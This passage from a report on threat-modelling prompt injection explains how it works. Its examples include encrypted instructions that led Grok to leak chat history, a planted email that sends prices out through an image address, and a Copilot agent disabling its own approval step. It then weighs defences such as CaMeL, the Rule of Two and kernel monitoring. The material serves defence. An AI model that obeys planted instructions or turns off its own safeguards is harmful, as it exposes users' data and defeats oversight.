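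Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack designed to hide harmful instructions from scanners by encrypting them. Adversa, which sells security products for AI agents, tested Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page where the attacker has placed the encrypted instructions, along with the key and directions for decrypting them.

The encrypted instructions look like meaningless characters to the scanner, and scanners of this kind do not run the decryption needed to recover them. Simpler disguises, such as replacing each letter with another, are less reliable because a model can often read them directly. The assistant can recover strongly encrypted text only by running code, which Grok has a tool to do.

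Grok decrypts the text in its own sandbox, so the harmful instructions first appear in the tool's output, after the check on the incoming page has finished. According to Adversa, Grok also treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than a web page, even though the attacker wrote all of the decrypted text. Grok then follows the instructions and sends the user's chat history to the attacker. The user doesn't have to click anything and sees no warning.

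Adversa reported the attack to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It has withheld the working text and gives no success rate for Grok. Adversa also used encryption to get forbidden content from Google's Gemini, but the user supplied the text, so the test does not measure data theft. The technique's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, which suggests a developer can make it much less effective.

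A scanner could flag any page that combines encrypted text with directions for decrypting it. That might catch this version of the attack, but it would also block some programming tutorials, and an attacker could split the material between two pages or find another way to assemble the instructions later. The scanner could also check the sandbox's output, which would be readable, but it could still miss an innocently worded request.

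Adversa recommends recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record when a tool transforms the text. Text decrypted from a stranger's page would then still count as untrusted, as would a summary of a stranger's payment description. The software could require approval before any tool call that depends on untrusted text. The Grok case shows that a likelihood estimate can apply a scanner's detection rate only to text that is readable when the scanner checks it.

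### From one attempt to a year of attempts

Suppose that each attack has a 1% chance of success and that 200 attempts reach an assistant in a year. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Even a very low success rate per email can make at least one successful attack likely over a year. But real attempts are rarely independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low.

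Many attempts are copies of one another. Khodayari and Acharya found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions in their collection. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 200 times has a 1% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks 200 wordings independently has an 87% chance, although the average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of at least one success when they share a wording or a target.

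Gray Swan measured a success rate of 4.7% per attempt against Opus 4.5. At that rate, the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed within a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, presumably because some of the test situations were much harder to attack than others. When NIST repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, also below the almost 100% expected from independent attempts.

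Copied attacks can also do more damage when they work. In the example with one wording, the average is still two successes a year, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 200 attempts succeed, perhaps against 200 different employees. A team that records only the chance of at least one success would miss the scale of the damage, so it should also estimate how many accounts a single working message could affect.

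The formula underestimates the chance of success when an attacker learns from each failure, as Cato's AI agents did with Copilot, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The starting figure may also be too low if it comes from a test with familiar attacks, as NIST's 11% did. The number of attempts is uncertain too, because filters remove some messages and the assistant never retrieves others.

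The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts at 1% | 87% |
| Filters and retrieval let only 20 of them reach the model | 18% |
| 200 copies of one wording, which has a 1% chance of always working | 1% |
| 200 independent attempts at 5%, after the attacker improves the wording | Over 99.9% |

No published study supplies all the numbers needed to estimate the risk for a particular workplace assistant, so a single percentage in a risk register would be falsely precise. A range with stated assumptions reflects the uncertainty better, with separate entries for mass attacks and targeted attacks on the organisation. The team can improve the estimate by counting the suspicious messages the assistant retrieves, which is a better measure of exposure than the number the email filter detects.

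A threat model should state the number of attempts behind any success rate it uses. If the true rate were 1%, 48 independent attempts would all fail about 62% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent attempts that all fail. The result applies only to the attacks, product version and settings tested.

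## CaMeL and the Agents Rule of Two: designs that assume the model can be deceived

Some designers assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, and build software around it that limits what a deceived model can do. CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, is a design for assistants in which a stranger's text cannot add actions to the user's task. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from the same year, is a test of which abilities an assistant can have at once without supervision.

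Such designs give up some usefulness for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The patterns in that paper deliberately limit which tasks an agent can solve.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023. A planning model takes the user's request and can call tools but never sees outside text, which is processed by a separate reading model that has no tools. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the reading model cannot carry it out.

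In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a gap that DeepMind's researchers found in this pattern. The reading model still supplies details that the plan needs, such as an email address. An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan can change the address instead, and the assistant carries out the user's request with the attacker as the recipient.

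CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where data came from. It handles a request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of Python, containing the tool calls that the task may need.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. When a line fetches an email, the interpreter stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
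3. When the program needs a detail from that text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then returns "allow" or "deny".

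The labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. They give the software a record of whose text produced each part of a request, which a confused deputy lacks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give an example of a policy that restricts who may receive data. Let R(v) be the set of people allowed to read a value v. A call may send v to a recipient r only if

r ∈ R(v).

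If a program combines two values, a and b, whose permitted readers are R(a) and R(b), only readers in both sets, R(a) ∩ R(b), may receive the result. An attacker can't bypass this rule by rewording an email, because the interpreter checks each value's reader label, not the email's wording.

### Sending the report to Anna

Suppose an employee tells the assistant to send the sales report to Anna and adds that her address is in her last email. The email that the assistant finds actually comes from an attacker posing as Anna. It gives the attacker's address as hers and includes an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The planning model might write this program:

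```
email   = find_last_email(sender_name="Anna")
address = ask_reading_model("Find Anna's address", email)
report  = open_file("sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planning model wrote the program before the software opened the email, so the program has no line that forwards the mailbox. The email's instruction to forward it reaches only the reading model, which cannot act on it.

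The false address does get through. The reading model may return it without being deceived in any unusual way, since the email really does give that address as Anna's. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter has these labels:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | An outside sender | The employee |
| `address` | An outside sender, through the reading model | The employee |
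| `report` | The company's file store | The employee, the sales team and Anna's real address |

The attacker's address is not among the report's permitted readers, so either the policy denies the call or the assistant shows the employee the address and asks for approval. This works even if the attacker fully controls the reading model's answer.

CaMeL depends on accurate labels. If a colleague had made the report public, everyone would be a permitted reader and the policy would allow the call. Oversharing therefore weakens CaMeL as well as ordinary assistants.

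The policy can also block a legitimate request. If Anna works for a customer and nobody has listed her as a reader of the report, the interpreter treats her real address like the attacker's. Willison describes a version in which the assistant may send email to addresses the user already trusts but must ask about any others, so the employee would have to recognise Anna's address.

### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

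Several research groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment that NIST also used. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, includes a CaMeL run on all 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured ordinary agents without CaMeL.

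| Source | Tasks | Defence | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | All, with GPT-5.5 | None | 88.7% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | All, with GPT-4.1 | None | 75.3% |
| *SecureClaw* | All | CaMeL | 29 of 97, or 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking | CaMeL, policies off | About twice the rate with policies on |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48, or 37.5% |

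The groups used different set-ups, so subtracting one group's result from another's would not show how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL to its own test software, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL solved. The competing defence solved 59 of the 97 tasks. None of the 629 attacks in that test succeeded against CaMeL.

The banking result shows the effect of the policies alone. Garby and colleagues attribute the drop to restrictions so strict that they make many tasks impossible. They also cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which CaMeL solved 7 of 21 with its policies on.

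Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the separation alone, without any policies, affected performance on 112 professional tasks from a different benchmark. Several agents shared the work on each task. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop seems to be smaller for stronger models, but it was still considerable.

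Much of this disadvantage comes from planning in advance. CaMeL's planning model has to write code for tool output it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at each output before deciding what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably. Planning is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one version's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

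CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the reading model. But the separation can protect privacy. Willison notes that the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the planning model's provider need not see the private data.

### Attacks that CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL cannot ensure that an answer is true. If a customer asks about recent payments, the reading model has to process the payment descriptions, and the customer is allowed to see the result. The attack on Bunq's assistant could still have worked, because showing the customer a phishing message doesn't require a forbidden tool call. The app could use the labels to remove links from any answer based on outside text, but they don't show whether a summary is accurate.

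A user can also ask the assistant to follow an outside document. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, with data-flow rules like CaMeL's and a way for the plan to mark outside data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers saw the same kind of failure in their tests and consider it outside their threat model. An accounts department needs to include it in its own threat model, because paying invoices from outsiders is part of its work.

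Garby and colleagues separated the attacks that CaMeL's architecture stops from those that need a policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would not normally appear in the user's plan, such as a payment during a request for a summary. In the other 47, the plan already contained a step that the attacker could misuse. CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs when policies were on, but some attacks succeeded when they were off. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that turned the file's text into tool calls, which meant an attacker who controlled that text could determine the agent's actions.

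CaMeL's tracking does not catch every leak. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL does not label the variable as depending on the balance. The program could then send out "rich" and reveal that the balance is high. Another leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts can reveal that data bit by bit.

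Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking prevents such flows unless a program explicitly relaxes the rules. CaMeL has no comparable proof, so a security document would be wrong to describe CaMeL's tracking as mathematically guaranteed. An attacker would still find these leaks hard to exploit, because the planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text.

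### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an agent that read a database, an agent that sent messages, and a coordinator that gave both their tasks. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

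The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model followed the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for trusted instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any request that has tool output in the instruction field, and it keeps the labels when data moves to the next agent. That agent's planning model receives only the instructions.

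On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another as an instruction. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but this may be due more to the age of the attacks than to the model's robustness.

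Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Outside data can still influence which planned branch runs, but it can't add a new one. A team with several agents should therefore mark a trust boundary wherever one agent's output becomes another's instructions.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does not require a new architecture. A developer checks whether an agent can do each of these things within a single session:

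- A. Process untrusted input.
- B. Access sensitive systems or private data.
- C. Change something or communicate externally.

An unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties. If a task needs all three in the same session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Starting a new session clears the text the model has read. Meta borrowed the name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for reducing memory bugs in browser code that handles untrusted input.

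Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that could have all three properties. The developer can remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads emails only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| B | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with a real mailbox |
| C | It emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to anyone else |

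A session can also move from one pair to another. An agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because planted text from the web may still be in the model's context.

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *Prompt injection* that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B could therefore change things only where the changes don't matter much, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

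Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers must still decide which systems are sensitive. A public web page might contain no private data, yet a false announcement on it could do serious damage. Under his definition, permission to edit that page should count as both B and C.

The other pairs carry risks too. An assistant with untrusted input and private data can mislead its user, as Bunq's did. Meta calls misinformation in an answer a lower-consequence outcome, but a misled bank customer could lose their account. The safety of an assistant with private data and outside communication depends on which senders its developer trusts. The phishing email that Barracuda found had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so an assistant that trusted all internal mail might have read it.

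Developers can also misclassify an agent by overlooking an outbound channel. A team might conclude that Copilot in Outlook lacks C because the user has to send its drafts, and overlook that images can also carry data out, as they did in EchoLeak.

### When human approval protects

Approval is useful when it shows the user what the software is about to do. In Anna's case, the screen should show the full email address, the name of the file and the fact that the address came from an outside message. Asking only whether to send the report to Anna would be useless, because the employee has already requested that. CaMeL can show where the address came from because its interpreter records the source. It also asks for approval only when a policy does not allow the call.

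User approval becomes less reliable when requests are frequent. DeepMind's researchers warn of user fatigue, and Willison describes people who start saying yes to everything. He cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Neither Willison nor Meta estimates how often this happens, so a threat model should not assume that approval stops a fixed share of attacks.

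The agent must also be unable to change the setting that controls the approval step. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, CVE-2025-53773. Instructions in a file or issue led the agent to disable confirmation by editing a settings file, and then to run the attacker's command.

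Continuous supervision also needs testing. OpenAI said its Atlas browser had a "Watch Mode" that would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user left the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent kept working after he switched to another application. He preferred the browser's logged-out mode, in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, so the user has fewer decisions to make.

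Some actions are too frequent or obscure for anyone to approve. Nobody would check the address of every image in a chat, so the software has to restrict image requests itself. Meta accepts that approval may not work for background tasks and is researching agents that supervise other agents, though an attacker might deceive those too. Human approval suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as the first payment to a new account, where the user can check the details with someone they know.

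### Intent-to-execution integrity

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a complete defence would have to achieve. It compares an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code specifies. A secure agent should likewise do what the user's request specifies. The paper divides this goal into four properties and rates existing defences against them.

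| Property | Requirement | Example of a failure | Rating for CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Each action follows from an authenticated user's instruction | The agent forwards files because an email told it to | Full |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin permits | Passwords from a settings file end up in a report to a colleague | Full |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text does not change the agent's conclusions | Self-praise in a research paper improves its review | None |
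| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | An image tool secretly copies the user's login key | None |

For judgment integrity, Qu and colleagues give a formal condition. Let q be the user's request, d the outside material and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If an attacker adds text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

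None of the defences examined guarantees that this condition holds. CaMeL can keep outside text from influencing the choice of tools, but an agent asked to review a paper still has to read it. The condition also requires someone to decide which text is irrelevant. A supplier's claim that an order is urgent might be manipulation or the most important fact in the email.

CaMeL does not ensure that tools do only what they declare, which matters most for agents that use software from strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious skills in a public collection for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Even if CaMeL chose the right skill and gave it only permitted data, the skill could still steal files in the background. A sandbox can limit the damage, but it doesn't guarantee that the skill does only what it declares.

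Their full rating for CaMeL on data flow does not fit the leaks that Garby and colleagues found, and their full rating on instructions holds only within a single agent, as the test with Julie showed. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, not experimental results. The four properties are still a useful checklist, because they show that a defence can control every tool call and yet leave the user with a false answer.

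### Enforcement below the model

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. CaMeL decides at each tool call whether the action is authorised. Kashyap and colleagues moved this decision down to the operating system.

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Argus, a defence for Linux, monitors these requests and compares them with the task the user gave the agent. It handles common cases with fixed rules and analyses the meaning of unclear ones. If an action does not fit the task, Argus stops the process responsible and reports the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try another way. It ends the whole session only after repeated violations.

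Across four models, Argus's defence success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. An administrator can add Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code, whereas CaMeL requires a different way of running tools. The lowest result shows that enforcement outside the model is not necessarily deterministic. Argus has to interpret the user's request to decide which actions fit it, and it can get this wrong.

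Argus also works only where the administrator controls the computer, so a company cannot install it on Microsoft's servers to protect Copilot. When an agent uses a remote service, the kernel on the agent's computer may detect a connection to an approved server but not everything the service does with the request.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to work out why an agent proposes an action. After a tool returns outside text, the software replays the agent's next decision with the apparent instructions removed. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the outside text probably caused it. The software then cleans the text and lets the task continue.

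No attack succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests of AgentSentry, and the agents completed an average of 76.1% of tasks while under attack. The defence interfered with 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, but AgentSentry still depends on correctly recognising and removing an attacker's influence. It therefore reduced risk in testing but lacks the fixed limits of a CaMeL policy.

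### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Accurate labels, suitable policies, honest tools and a correct interpreter | Outside text cannot add steps to a single agent's plan, provided the plan does not turn that text into tool calls | Many tasks, longer running times and regular policy maintenance |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same, with every agent using the protocol | Outside text cannot add steps to another agent's plan | A further 3.2 points of task success on average |
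| Agents Rule of Two | The team has identified every input, sensitive system and outbound channel | An unsupervised session lacks one condition for the most serious attacks | One of the three abilities, or constant supervision |
| Human approval | The user sees the real details and checks them, and the agent cannot turn approval off | The action waits for a decision, which may be wrong | Interruptions and fatigue |
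| Argus | A secure Linux kernel and a correct interpretation of the task | No complete guarantee | About 2% to 3% of usefulness in tests |
| AgentSentry | A trusted local system that can replay decisions and clean outside text | No complete guarantee | Extra model runs and some interference with harmless actions |

A company that builds its own agent can use CaMeL's separation for predictable work, such as copying fields from an invoice into an accounting system. The plan for such a task changes little between requests, so the company can write specific policies and test them. It could leave open-ended research to a separate agent with no access to private data.

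A company that buys a hosted assistant usually can't change how the model plans or calls tools, but it can still apply the Rule of Two through the vendor's settings. Excluding outside email removes one source of untrusted input, blocking sensitive sites reduces the assistant's access to private data, and a restriction such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes outbound channels. The company has to check that its settings completely remove one of the rule's three properties, not just one source or channel.

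## What NCSC, NIST and OWASP guidance asks teams to describe

Policies like CaMeL's and settings like Lockdown Mode limit what an attacker can do, but some risk always remains, and someone has to accept it or stop using the assistant for that task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) builds its advice on prompt injection around this choice. Other bodies help teams describe the risk before they decide. NIST classifies attacks, OWASP ranks risks, MITRE catalogues attackers' techniques, and the European standards body ETSI sets requirements.

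### The NCSC's case against the SQL comparison

The NCSC's advice appears in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 by its technical director for platforms research, named only as David C. He begins by explaining that SQL injection can be fixed because databases already distinguish commands from data. Remedies for other old flaws work the same way. For example, some ARM processors tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tag.

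A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Filters for planted instructions, markers around outside text, and training that favours the developer's instructions are all attempts to add one. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy that is "inherently confusable". He sees no equivalent of Hardy's remedy for a model, so an organisation can only make attacks less likely and limit the harm when one succeeds. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

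Tests with adaptive attacks support this argument for the model itself. It is less clear-cut for a whole system, because a design like CaMeL can limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds. David C's post cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on mitigation through design, so he evidently does not think that design is futile. The comparison with SQL still fails in another respect, because a website can send commands and data separately with almost no loss of function, whereas an assistant using CaMeL can no longer do many tasks.

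David C also fears a wave of prompt injection attacks, like the earlier wave of SQL injection, if developers add language models to most applications without planning for the risk. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came after a decade of breaches. Confirmed thefts through prompt injection were still rare in 2026, which is compatible with his warning because SQL injection attacks also took years to become common.

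### The recommended steps and the ETSI baseline

David C's first step is to make developers and the people who own the risk aware of prompt injection and of the fact that no product will remove the risk. He advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for one that can explain how it reduces the risk.

To estimate impact during design, he suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. A team would then describe an email tool as letting a stranger send any message in the employee's name. This estimate is too high if software outside the model restricts the tool, as a CaMeL policy does. It can also be too low, because an attacker can make the model give a false answer without calling any tool.

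David C also recommends that a model have no more privileges while processing someone's text than that person has, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could not then open the company's files. The rule would also block some useful work, such as comparing a supplier's email with a confidential draft contract. If the model has already read the draft when the email arrives, taking away its access to files does not remove the draft from its context, so the software has to close the outbound channels too.

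His third group of steps makes attacks harder. It includes marking outside text, for which he cites Microsoft's research. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers get past them by rewording.

For the last step, monitoring, David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. Watching for failed calls should work better for an agent a company built itself than for a hosted product such as Copilot, where an attacker can practise on another customer's copy. A full log contains whatever confidential text the model read, so the threat model has to list the log as an asset.

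The NCSC aligned these steps with ETSI's TS 104 223, a baseline of security requirements for AI models and systems that has since become a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Much like David C's post, they include raising awareness, designing for security and monitoring behaviour. The requirements are worded so that an assessor can check them.

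One of the baseline's 13 principles covers threat modelling. Developers and operators have to analyse the threats to their system, and repeat this when they add or change a setting. If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it has to tell the operator, who can then include the threat in its own threat model. An organisation that buys an assistant therefore has reason to ask the vendor in writing which prompt injection risks remain. The baseline doesn't specify which of the organisation's files are worth stealing or which product features can send data out.

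### How NIST would classify a hostile email

A hostile email much like the one in EchoLeak makes the differences between the schemes easier to see. A stranger writes to an employee about several everyday subjects, so that the assistant is likely to retrieve the message. When the employee asks a routine question, the model follows a request planted in the email. It opens a confidential price list that the employee is allowed to read and puts some of the prices into the address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image, which sends those prices to the stranger's server.

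NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. The four goals in attacks on generative models are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information, and get the model to produce something its developer prohibits. Capabilities include controlling the training data or the model, sending the model queries, and controlling a resource it will read. In these terms, the hostile email is an indirect prompt injection that uses resource control to compromise privacy.

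A team can use the capability to work out who can alter what its assistant reads. The goals help the team find attacks that nobody has reported yet. If the same email changed a supplier's bank details in the assistant's answer, it would be an attack on integrity. For each source of outside text, the team can ask what an attacker could achieve with it under each goal. Five sources and four goals make 20 combinations, and the team can dismiss some of them quickly.

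These labels don't describe how the data gets out. They would be the same if the prices had left through a link in a saved file, as in ReLeak, although a browser's content policy can affect only the image.

Vassilev and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about defences as the NCSC. They say current measures do not fully protect against every attack technique, and suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. Their examples include using several models with different permissions, which is the idea behind the dual-LLM pattern.

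NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft, by Hamin and four colleagues (2026), builds on the 2025 edition, AI 100-2, and keeps its title. It calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used since an executive order of 29 September 2026. Anyone who searches NIST's site only for "AI" could miss it.

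The draft focuses on attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its separate index of attacks on agents lets other documents cite a particular attack instead of a whole chapter. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, and covers how to select controls elsewhere, including in its control overlays. Until the final version appears, a threat model can take its definitions from the 2025 edition and note that they may change.

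In June 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to NIST, the proof supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. This is a reason to give every control in a threat model a date for its next test, but the proof does not help a team estimate how likely a particular attack is to succeed.

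### What OWASP's two lists rank

OWASP publishes separate lists for applications that use language models and for agents. The current list for applications is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, dated 3 August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, gives the agent list's release date as 9 December 2025 and names EchoLeak among the incidents behind the list.

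| Rank | Language-model applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Unexpected Code Execution |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Memory and Context Poisoning |
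| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Cascading Failures |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Rogue Agents |

According to Respan (2026), which sells software for testing AI agents, OWASP's first list covers a model that is a component of an application, and its second covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. Many incidents fall on the boundary, so OWASP advises teams to read both lists. Both lists apply to an assistant that answers questions about a mailbox and can also send messages.

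OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that this input can come from a legitimate user. A supplier could therefore report that it had tested for prompt injection, OWASP's top risk, after trying only jailbreaks typed into the chat box. A buyer should ask whether the test included instructions in emails and files.

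A vote by practitioners counts for three quarters of the 2026 ranking, and a record of incidents counts for one quarter. According to Respan, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Earlier editions relied on the vote alone.

On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against injection that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, if thefts went unnoticed, or if databases recorded a flaw like EchoLeak once, however many customers it exposed. The voters may also have commercial interests, since companies that sell AI security products contribute to the list, and the OWASP GenAI Security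 Project (2026) counts several among its sponsors. Prompt injection's first place on the list is therefore a good reason to include it in a threat model, but teams can't use the ranking to estimate how likely an attack is.

Misinformation, by contrast, came close to last in the vote but ranked among the leading risks in the incident data, as Respan reports, so it rose from ninth to seventh. OWASP defines it as wrong or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an action. The category includes a model's own mistakes, so most of these incidents may not have involved an attacker. They still suggest that people and software act on wrong answers more often than practitioners expect, which makes a planted falsehood like the one at Bunq more dangerous.

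Excessive Agency moved from sixth to third, and it was the clearest case in which both the vote and the record indicated a rising risk. OWASP traces it to tools that can do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and important actions that no one has to confirm. To apply this entry, a team first has to decide how much access the assistant needs, which can't be determined from a list.

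### The same email, step by step

MITRE's ATLAS, the catalogue that includes Zenity Labs' case of the altered bank details, groups attack techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out. Its entries come from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, and its case studies show how attackers combine techniques.

The table matches each step of the hostile email to the closest entries, though another analyst might choose different ones.

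| Step | OWASP, applications | OWASP, agents | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes an email that matches many questions | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | No close match | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| The model follows the planted request | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form |
| The assistant opens the price list with the employee's permission | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
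| The browser loads the image, with the prices in its address | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Improper Output Handling | No close match | LLM Response Rendering |

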